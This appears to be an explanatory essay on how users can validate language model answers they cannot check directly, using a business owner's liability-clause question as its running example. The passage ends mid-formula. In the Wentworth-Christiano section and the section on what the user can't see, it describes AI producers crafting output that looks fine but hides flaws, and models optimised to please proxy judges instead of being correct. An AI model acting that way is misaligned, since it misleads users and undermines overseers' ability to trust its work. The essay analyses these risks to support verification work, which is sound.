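# Validating language model outputs when the correct answer is unknown to the user

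## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Validating a language model's output means deciding whether to accept it as correct. A user who has the right answers can compare the output with them. But people increasingly ask models questions because they don't know the answer, so they must rely on indirect checks, such as asking again, looking for contradictions, or paying an expert to review a few cases. These checks differ greatly in what they can establish.

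Suppose a storage provider loses years of a small business's records and points to a contract clause that caps its liability at the fees paid. The owner, who has no legal training, asks a language model whether the clause is enforceable. The model replies in four well-organized paragraphs that it probably is, with an exception for gross negligence, and cites a statute and two court decisions.

Without legal training, the owner can check whether the answer addresses this clause or only liability caps in general, whether the two decisions exist, whether the statute contains the quoted words, and whether the last paragraph contradicts the first. The owner can't judge whether the decisions are still good law and apply to this kind of contract, or whether the answer leaves out the one exception that would decide the case. Omissions are the hardest to catch because nothing in the text shows that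 something is missing. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026), four small, inexpensive models drafted nearly 9,000 contract clauses. One draft, which would look fine to a lay reader, capped the provider's liability at the fees paid but left out exceptions for confidentiality, fraud and infringement of intellectual property, which weakens its enforceability.

People act on such answers. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public attitudes, found that respondents already trust model output on health and legal matters. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit accounts of people using a model on a real legal problem of their own. Only 17.3 percent reported checking the output independently, against another model, a legal source or a professional. Some will have checked without mentioning it,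 so this figure is a minimum. Owens and colleagues' explanation is that people turned to the model because they lacked legal expertise, and judging whether its answer is correct takes that same expertise. The users could judge whether the text looked like a lawyer's work, whether it was specific, and whether several models agreed.

Intuition doesn't fill the gap either. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that lay people tend to believe courts will enforce terms they find unfair and never truly consented to. All eight models in the study showed the same pattern when answering in the role of a person, and most answered more like lay people than legal professionals. The owner's intuition and the model's answer could therefore agree because both reflect the same mistaken belief.

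### Where the correct answer is

How much checking is possible depends on who has the answer, or could get it. Three situations recur.

Someone else may know the correct answer. If a statute plainly voids liability caps of this kind, a specialist could quickly tell the owner, or the owner could look it up in a source the specialist would trust. A firm with thousands of such questions can pay the specialist to answer thirty of them and see how often the model was right. This is the easiest case, but *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that a human lawyer's answer also needs evaluating and that some legal questions have several viable answers.

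In other cases nobody has the answer yet, but someone could find it with enough work. A legal question, for instance, may take a week of research because the case law is scattered. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which a model has to extract one number from an irregular table in each of a million PDF files. Anyone can confirm a single result by opening the file, but nobody will open a million. The sensible approach is to limit the effort, either by doing the full work on a sample or by testing a consequence of the answer that is easier to check than the answer itself. Much depends on whether checking an answer takes less work than producing it, and on whether the answer comes with material that makes it easy to check.

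Sometimes nobody knows the correct answer, and no amount of money will produce it on demand. The standard example is an open mathematical conjecture. Users can't ask an expert for the answer or have a sample of outputs graded against it. They can still look for contradictions, test consequences, compare independent attempts and have other models screen the candidates. They can also require a formal proof if the claim allows one, which puts mathematics in a much better position than most fields. Law is an unusual case because, if no court has ruled on a type of clause, the first ruling will partly create the answer rather than discover it.

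Checks that work when nobody knows the answer also work when an expert does, and people often use them in that case because experts are expensive. But a check that works when an expert knows the answer may not work when nobody does. Judging a poem falls outside the problem because no fact makes one verdict correct. *LLM’s Verification Problem* excludes such tasks for similar reasons.

### Why the same question gets different answers

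A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Suppose that after "The clause is" the model gives "enforceable" a probability of 70 percent and "unenforceable" 20 percent (invented numbers). Out of ten users asking the same question, about seven will get a yes and two a no. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the text that follows will usually support whichever word was drawn. Newer models generate a long stretch of working before they answer, but the working is sampled too, so chance still affects the answer, starting from an earlier point.

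In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

Many systems have a setting called temperature that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero it always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable, but output from commercial services often varies anyway (Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured the effect on 500 hard questions from US appeals on which the judges had split. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave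 conflicting answers on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. One suspected cause is tiny differences in arithmetic between servers, though outsiders can't confirm it.

Those models are old now, but the variation persists. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, using questions that call for a list. Two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32 percent of the time. These products also search the web, which may add to the variation. Changing the wording can make answers even less consistent. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios, each phrased nine ways, and asked whether the scenario was covered or not covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both verdicts across the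 nine phrasings.

An answer that changes between runs isn't necessarily wrong, and one that stays the same isn't necessarily right. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The opposite answers gave different weight to the arguments, much as the judges had. A stable answer can still be wrong because a model that has absorbed a common mistake will repeat it.

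### Why a wrong answer reads as well as a right one

Training makes a model good at producing text that resembles its training text, and legal writing is far more regular in its form than in its facts. The stock phrases of a legal opinion appear many times, while the holding of a minor decision may appear once. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on errors from the share of facts that appear only once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. Later training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a correct answer and nothing for that response, so guessing improves the model's expected score.

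The results can fool professionals, at least briefly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which included writing a judgment. The examiners found the style and language exceptionally good, and at first glance the judgments seemed legally valid to them. But every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. The clauses that Narayanan and Singh collected are similar, with 22.9 percent rated as problematic or potentially unenforceable and another 36.3 percent as ambiguous or risk-prone. The raters were a panel of models, and people reviewed only about a tenth of the output, so the exact shares deserve some doubt.

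Readers tend to make the problem worse by trusting answers for the wrong reasons. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 participants in which adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Clickable sources and inconsistencies within an explanation each reduced reliance on incorrect answers. This is mildly good news for the business owner, because a layperson can follow up sources and look for contradictions.

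A garbled answer is more likely to be wrong. But nearly all current language model output is fluent, including the wrong answers, so users can't rely on fluency to tell which answers are right.

### What black-box access leaves out

Most people use a model through a chat window or an API, which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. Access is black-box when the user has only the inputs and outputs. Only the provider can see the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the model's internal activity. A black-box user can still repeat a question, reword it, break it into parts, or pass the answer to a different model.

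Steyvers and colleagues obtained token probabilities from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 through the models' APIs and used them to measure each model's confidence, which their participants never saw. Many current models no longer provide these probabilities. Microsoft lists both temperature and token probabilities among the settings that reasoning models (those that generate working before an answer) do not support. However, one user in a developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported still getting some probabilities from GPT-5.1.

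Providers also withhold the text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says users can get a summary and a count of the tokens used, but not the raw text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the API for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, omits the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary, and a request that sets the temperature can return an error. A validation method that needs token probabilities or adjustable randomness may therefore not run on the model someone uses.

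### Oracles, validators and an awkward piece of arithmetic

The ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it. An oracle is any reliable way to check whether an answer is correct, such as a calculator for long division. A label is a correct answer supplied for an example, usually by a person. If a lawyer writes down the correct answers to thirty of the owner's questions, the owner has thirty labels.

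Usually there is no oracle, so people use a validator, a fallible procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an answer without access to the ground truth. Examples include a second model that grades the first model's answer and the rule "accept the answer if three runs agree". Checks that work without an oracle are called oracle-free.

How good is a validator? "Right 90 percent of the time" sounds like an answer, and it can be badly misleading. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 answers to hard questions and only 50 are correct. The base rate, meaning the share of candidate answers that are correct before any check, is 5 percent. Now apply a validator that gives the right verdict on nine out of ten correct answers and on nine out of ten wrong ones. (All of these numbers are invented.)

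| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The validator gets 900 of its 1,000 verdicts right, but 95 of the 140 answers it accepts are wrong. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 45/140, or about 32 percent. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, is 45/50, or 90 percent. Precision is low because 950 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so accepting even a tenth of them lets in more wrong answers than there are correct ones.

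Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of wrong answers that the validator accepts. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With a base rate of 50 percent, the same validator would have a precision of 90 percent. At a base rate of 5 percent, raising recall to 100 percent increases precision only to 34 percent, whereas cutting *f* from 10 percent to 1 percent increases it to 83 percent. On hard questions, then, a validator is useful mainly because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. Overall accuracy hardly reflects this, since a useless validator that rejects every answer would still be right 95 percent of the time at this base rate.

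A similar problem occurs in real contract work. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models on 510 contracts. Their overall accuracy was 86 to 89 percent, but they made content errors on 51 to 57 percent of the clauses they detected. The second range covers only clauses the models did find, so the base rate isn't the cause here. Still, a buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would be misled in much the same way.

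Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to using AI to check AI. They argue that agreement between samples and grading by a model measure the internal state of models, not correspondence with the truth. That seems right, but a validator can be useful without measuring truth directly. It needs *r* to be well above *f*, so that acceptance raises the odds that an answer is correct, as in the invented example, where it multiplies them by nine. Fluency fails that test because *r* and *f* are both close to 100 percent. For any other validator, the two values must be found empirically, and measuring them directly requires labels or an oracle. The base rate must also be estimated, which is hardest for questions that nobody has answered.

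## When checking an answer is harder than producing it

Some answers take far less work to check than to produce, even for someone with no correct answer to compare them with. The standard example is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get each entry of the product *AB*, you multiply a row of *A* by a column of *B*, number by number, and add the results. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a model outputs *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (42, 51), as the product.

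Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test in 1977 that can show that a matrix *C* is not the product *AB* without computing *AB*. The checker picks a random list *v* of zeros and ones, computes *Bv*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares that with *Cv*. If *C* equals *AB*, the two always match.

With *v* = (1, 1), *Bv* is (11, 15), and *A*(*Bv*) and *Cv* are both (41, 93), so *C* passes. With *v* = (1, 0), *A*(*Bv*) is (19, 43) but *Cv* is (19, 42), so *C* is wrong. The true second row is (43, 50), but the model gave (42, 51). The two errors cancelled when *v* = (1, 1) added the entries together.

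Two of the four possible choices of *v*, (0, 0) and (1, 1), miss this error. For a wrong matrix of any size, at most half the choices miss the error, as Chen (2026) briefly explains in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*. Switching only the number in *v* that multiplies a wrong entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row by exactly the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero for both choices of *v*. A wrong product therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty independent trials.

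Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000. One trial of the test takes about 3*n*², or three million, so twenty trials take 60 million. The test is close to ideal as a validator because its recall is 100 percent and it accepts almost no wrong answers, so its precision stays high even when very few candidates are correct.

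*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the test to a matrix product from a language model and requires the matrices to be final before the checker draws *v*, since a producer who knew *v* in advance could build a wrong matrix that passes. The amount of computation saved also depends on the problem. *Maverick* (2026) points out that checking the product of a matrix and a single column of numbers takes about as much computation as calculating it.

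In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with a version for Lean (software that checks proofs), that the number of additions, subtractions and multiplications needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices must grow at roughly *n*^2.25, even with the best possible method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument. By that result, Freivalds' test is faster than every possible way of multiplying large matrices, not just the ordinary method. But Chen proved that a check that must never make a mistake has the same growth rate as multiplication itself, so the saving comes entirely from tolerating a small, known chance of error.

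### Certificates, and what P versus NP leaves out

Multiplying two primes is easy, even when each has hundreds of digits. Suppose a recipient gets only the product and the claim that it has exactly two prime factors. The obvious way to confirm the claim is to find the factors, but some widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do that for numbers this large. If the producer also provides the factors, the recipient can multiply them and quickly test that each is prime.

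The factors are a certificate, meaning extra material supplied with an answer that makes it easy to check. A good certificate removes the need to trust whoever supplied it. The court decisions that a model cites to the business owner fall short of this. Looking them up can confirm that they exist, but someone still has to judge whether they apply.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. Most specialists expect that they differ, which would mean that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. The problem is still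 open. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026, and specialists have regarded this analogue as a warm-up since the late 1970s.

P versus NP is weak support for the view that checking is easier in general, though people often cite it as a reason to think so. NP includes only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it excludes the difficult cases by definition. The definition also doesn't guarantee that "no" answers are easy to check. Anyone can show that a contract contradicts itself by pointing to two clauses, but there may be nothing comparable to point to when it doesn't. And the theory describes how the computation required grows on the hardest cases of a precisely stated problem, so it is little help in judging whether a particular person can check a particular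 paragraph in the time available.

The prime-number example depends on the producer having chosen the number. If someone else had picked it, the producer would find the question as hard as the checker does. In general, a checker who knows the producer's method can repeat the work, so checking the answer to a given question need not be harder than answering it. Checking can be harder than producing when the producer may return anything that meets a requirement, as when a user asks a model to write a program or draft a clause.

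### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), disagree about how much it matters that checking an answer can be harder than producing it. They mainly want to know whether people can delegate research to AI systems and judge the results, but most of their arguments apply to anyone relying on a model.

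Wentworth first argues that the usual intuition comes from problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

The halting example alone is weaker evidence than it seems. It compares writing one convenient program with judging any program, but a program with no loops or recursive calls is as easy to judge as to write. Christiano compares it to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do this by making a twelve-inch pile, and only a pile barely over six inches needs careful measurement. A customer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one, just as a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it.

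This is a good reply, and it fits the arithmetic of validators, since rejecting wrong answers matters more than recall on hard questions. However, it assumes that the question has a clearer version, and a legal question on which courts disagree may not have one. It also assumes the customer can recognise an unclear case.

Wentworth disputes the second assumption. A check has to work on whatever the producer sends, and a producer working against the customer will look for output that seems obviously fine but isn't, so the customer has no reason to send it back.

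Christiano argues that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it, though he grants that an attacker can hide it in one place while a defender has to watch everywhere. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, for example, but a correct report of one is easy to verify, if necessary by carrying out the attack. People could therefore use other AI systems to look for flaws and judge only the reports. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

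In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which the argument breaks down. The flaw was easy to confirm once Heawood had found it.

Confirming individual flaws also doesn't show that none are left. If a reviewer finds nothing, the program may be sound or the reviewer may have missed its flaws. Finding nothing is useful evidence only if the user knows how often that reviewer catches flaws, which someone can estimate by planting known flaws in a program.

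Wentworth also objects to the evidence itself. He argues that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they can't verify, so not having seen any proves little. He thinks juries are unreliable partly because ordinary people often can't follow a correct objection, although juries could go wrong for plenty of other reasons. Christiano proposes looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields such as software where a successful attack eventually settles the argument. His proposal seems more useful, because it would let people measure something they can otherwise only argue about.

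Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how reliably a reviewer must catch errors. Wentworth argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error meant death. Christiano replies that nobody would dare to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. The right standard depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

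The version of Wentworth's argument that matters most for ordinary users applies even without an adversary. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, claims that most of the goods in his house are worse than they should be, in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. Because buyers don't notice these problems, manufacturers gain little by fixing them. He couldn't write down a test for which fridge best serves his long-term values. Even a formal proof that one fridge was best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. With outsourced code, specifying precisely what the program should do can take as much work as writing it, which also limits how much proof assistants can help.

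Readers of the essay replied that a buyer doesn't need the best possible fridge, and that civilisation depends on people relying on work they couldn't have done themselves. Christiano had made a similar point about research and engineering. Testing a graphics chip, for example, is far easier than designing and building one.

Both positions can be true. A shop-bought fridge is much better than a home-made one, but it may still be worse than another fridge the buyer could have bought for the same money. Christiano's argument is strong where the user can observe how well the result works. But the business owner can't observe whether legal advice is right until the dispute is over, and an answer that is better than the owner's own guess can still miss the point that decides the case. Wentworth's worry is more convincing for questions like that.

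### What the user can't see

Much of the expertise the owner lacks is knowing what to check. A lawyer would ask which jurisdiction governs the contract and whether the clause was negotiable. An owner who doesn't know that these questions matter will carefully check the wrong things.

Optimisation makes this problem worse because it rewards whatever the judge can see. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and many systems generate several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, a measurable stand-in for correctness such as a judge's preference. If the judge notices clear structure and confident citations but not a missing exception, answers will improve in structure and citations but still omit exceptions. The user ends up in much the same position as Wentworth's customer facing an adversary, even if nobody intends it.

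### Errors of omission

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured how much harder it is for models to produce a complete list than to judge a single item. In the simplest experiment, each of 240 tasks gave a model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model either listed every word that fitted the rule or answered yes or no for one word at a time. A program computed the correct answers. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

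| Model (no reasoning before the answer) | Listing all the words | Judging one word at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. When Chen and colleagues asked three of the smaller Qwen models to write the rule as a short program instead, and ran the program on the list, the scores were 0.98 or higher. Letting the two commercial models reason first also nearly removed the gap, raising their listing scores to 0.98 and 0.96. Current models usually reason before answering, so the table is weak evidence of how they would handle a simple rule today.

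The evidence from software tests is stronger. A test suite is a set of inputs with expected outputs, and it accepts a program only if every output matches. When four Qwen models judged whether a given program was correct, their F1 scores were between 0.74 and 0.90. The test suites they wrote rejected at least about 94 percent of the wrong programs but accepted only 19 to 42 percent of the correct ones, mostly because the models got the expected outputs wrong. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a good deal on this task but didn't help GPT-5.1. Discarding every suite that rejected a program already known to be correct cut false rejections to 5 percent or less, but a user who doesn't know the answer may have no such program.

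The same researchers then tested whether a reviewer can spot what is missing. They took 240 lists of words that share a meaning and made three versions of each: one intact, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words removed. A model reviewed each list and proposed changes. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 86 percent of the added words but restored only 15 percent of the removed ones. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38 percent, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per intact list, so it was largely guessing.

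GPT-5.1's results looked better before Chen and colleagues allowed for false alarms. On lists built from a mechanical rule, with all 15 candidate words in view, the model recovered planted omissions 64 percent of the time, but it also proposed additions to 54 percent of the lists that needed none. The difference between those rates was too small to distinguish from chance. For planted wrong words, the corresponding figures were 94 and 64 percent, a clear difference. In a separate collection of 43,227 scored items from a working system, omissions in model-written answer keys outnumbered wrong inclusions ten to one. That ratio is weaker evidence than the experiments because it depends on a model's own verdicts.

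The asymmetry also has a logical reason. A reviewer can question a wrong entry because it is on the page, but has to think of a missing one, which the original author failed to do. Even a reviewer who could check any single entry infallibly couldn't confirm that a list was complete without testing everything left out of it, unless the list came with some proof of coverage. With a reliable total, the reviewer could detect a gap but not identify the missing entry. Review that only removes errors therefore makes a list more precise without making it more complete.

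This suggests that the owner could get a list of the usual exceptions to liability caps from a legal reference work and ask the model about each one. Models handle these specific questions better than an open question about what is missing. The check can only be as complete as the reference work.

### Facts, computations and taste

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model or person produces correct answers and how well they recognise them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three forms of it in *The Future of Facts*. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it when someone else suggests it. The computational gap, where checking takes fewer steps than solving, underlies Freivalds' test and P versus NP. The aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great prose and writing it, which fewer people can do.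 No fact settles aesthetic judgments, so there is little to check them against.

Good performance on one kind of gap between checking and producing answers is weak evidence about performance on another. When a model recognises a correct date that it couldn't produce unprompted, this is because training left only enough of a trace to support a yes or no, not because checking the date takes fewer steps.

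Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. During later training on unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them faded more slowly. The researchers then trained the models on changed answers. The models started giving the new answer but continued to confirm the old one, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. Real updates rarely come with an explicit retraction, so a model might well confirm a repealed rule when asked about it. This is a serious problem for the owner, who needs to know whether the cited decisions are still good law.

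In May 2026 they reported a similar pattern in commercial models, using facts such as old basketball scores. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted correct scores 80 percent of the time and rejected wrong ones 88 percent of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking the model about each proposal singles out the right one in about 70 percent of cases and the wrong one in 2.4 percent. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. (This treats the two verdicts as independent.)

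Those numbers depend heavily on one of the two people being right. If only 5 percent of the proposed scores were correct, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of about 26 percent. More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve overall verification, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect scores. Models' ability to validate answers to questions that are hard for everyone is a separate matter, since the training data may contain no trace of the answer for them to recognise.

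### When checking is the easier task

Checking is likely to be easier when a wrong answer must leave a fault where the user can look. This holds when the answer makes a definite claim, the user knows what would count as correct, and either a certificate or a test with a known error rate is available. Claims that something exists are easier to check because one example is enough to prove them. Checking that nothing is missing or that no flaw remains usually requires searching through everything that could have gone wrong.

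The owner can often rework a request so that the answer is easier to check. Instead of asking whether a clause is enforceable, which calls for a judgment the owner can't assess, the owner can ask for the exact provision that would void it and look for the quotation in the current statute. If the answer contains more citations than the owner has time to read, it is better to pick some at random after the answer arrives than to read the first few, for the same reason that Freivalds' checker draws *v* last. The owner can also send back anything unclear, though this will discard some correct answers.

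Checking a quotation doesn't verify the legal conclusion, which depends on how a court would weigh the provision against the facts. For that, the owner would need a specialist's opinion or evidence of how often the model gets comparable questions right.

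## Agreement between repeated answers and between models

The business owner can't assess the model's legal conclusion directly, but can ask the same model again or ask several different models. Variation between one model's answers can be a sign of guessing, because a guessed date tends to change between runs while a well-known one stays the same. Both checks take little effort and no expertise, but they can only reveal mistakes that differ between answers, and different runs and models often make the same mistake.

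### Turning repetition into a signal

The user asks the same question several times, each time in a new conversation so that no answer can influence the next, and then groups the answers that mean the same thing. The largest group supplies the answer, and its share of the samples is a rough measure of confidence. Suppose the owner gets these five replies about the liability clause (all invented):

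| Reply | Group |
| --- | --- |
| Probably enforceable, unless the provider was grossly negligent | A |
| Yes, with an exception for gross negligence | A |
| A court would likely uphold it except in cases of gross negligence | A |
| No, a court would strike it down | B |
| Yes, without exceptions | C |

Self-consistency is a method that samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models reason step by step, drew 40 samples per question and compared only the final answers. PaLM-540B, a Google model, solved 56.5 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems with a single answer and 74.4 percent with the most common of 40 answers.

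Their explanation was that correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes end in different places. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, one sample is usually wrong, but the most common answer among 40 samples is almost always right. Voting finds the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct, so if one wrong answer comes up 50 percent of the time, the vote is almost always wrong with enough samples. The user would then do better to ask once, which still gives the right answer 40 percent of the time.

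The share of the largest group says nothing about how the other answers are spread. Semantic entropy takes the whole spread into account:

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

The sum runs over the groups, and *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. In the example the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32, or about 0.95. If the last two answers had agreed, it would be 0.67. With five answers, the entropy ranges from 0 when they all match to ln 5, or 1.61, when they all differ.

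Answers have to be grouped by meaning. The five replies above are all worded differently, so a measure that compared wordings would give the maximum of 1.61. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. They used a small language model to check this, and it was right on 93 to 96 percent of the cases they labelled by hand.

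Their version of the formula used token probabilities, which many current models don't provide. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found that counting the answers in each group works about as well, so the method can be used through an API that returns only text. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one 79 percent of the time.

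Grouping still takes some judgment. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others as 1998, and the software counted these as different meanings. Long answers are even harder to group because two good answers may cover different points. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's short biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions afresh. The owner could do the same with the four paragraphs of legal advice by asking, for example, which court decided a cited case and what it held.

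### Errors that repetition can't reveal

Farquhar and colleagues tried to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for no good reason. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar but wrong one. But if a model makes the same mistake in every sample, the entropy is zero, which indicates the highest possible certainty.

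Agreement between repeated answers is no better than chance, or slightly worse, at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question and separated the errors that appeared in every sample from the rest. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the errors that varied and 0.46 on those that didn't. The second result follows almost from the definition of entropy, since an error that never varies has an entropy of zero and no correct answer can score lower. Larger models made at least as many of these repeated errors as smaller ones.

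Consistent wrong answers can be common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by students on a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. One of the two tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of the cases, and in 48 percent of those its choice was wrong. The cheaper GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent, which suggests that the order of the options had influenced its choices and caused some of the agreement. Repeating a question word for word can't reveal this influence, so it makes sense to vary the phrasing and the order of the options.

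GPT-4.1 is an old model that answers without reasoning first. Ding also ran a small check on Claude models, which do reason. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of 48 questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. Ding suspects that a few questions have faulty answer keys, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower.

Althoubi isolated the effect of reasoning by testing two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of competition maths problems, the probability rose from 38 to 51 percent. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. In the validator formula, reasoning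 raises the base rate *b* but also tends to raise *f*, the share of wrong answers that pass the agreement test.

These effects roughly cancelled out. On the maths problems, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between one-sample accuracy and a perfect score, with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model reliably beat a plain count.

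*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains from self-consistency on newer models level off after a few samples and sometimes reverse, and recommends saving the method for difficult problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) seems to conflict with that advice. It reports that, for small models, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science questions tested.

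Both results make sense if voting helps mainly on questions of medium difficulty. It adds nothing on easy questions and does harm where the model's most probable answer is wrong. Counting the questions that voting hurts also overstates the harm, because a question that the model gets right 5 percent of the time can lose only 5 points of expected accuracy, while one that it gets right 60 percent of the time can gain 40. Users can't easily tell which questions voting will help. The *Backfires* study tried to predict this from the level of agreement and from token probabilities, and both attempts failed.

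Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. If the replies about the clause differ, the owner learns that some of them are wrong or that the law is unsettled, as it was in the appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used. A few samples are usually enough to reveal a disagreement. In Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60 percent fewer samples without increasing errors.

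### When two models accept the same false claim

Another model may not share the first one's mistakes. How much it adds as a checker depends on how often both accept the same false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if an error by one model makes an error by the other no more or less likely, and 1 if they accept exactly the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of false agreement as

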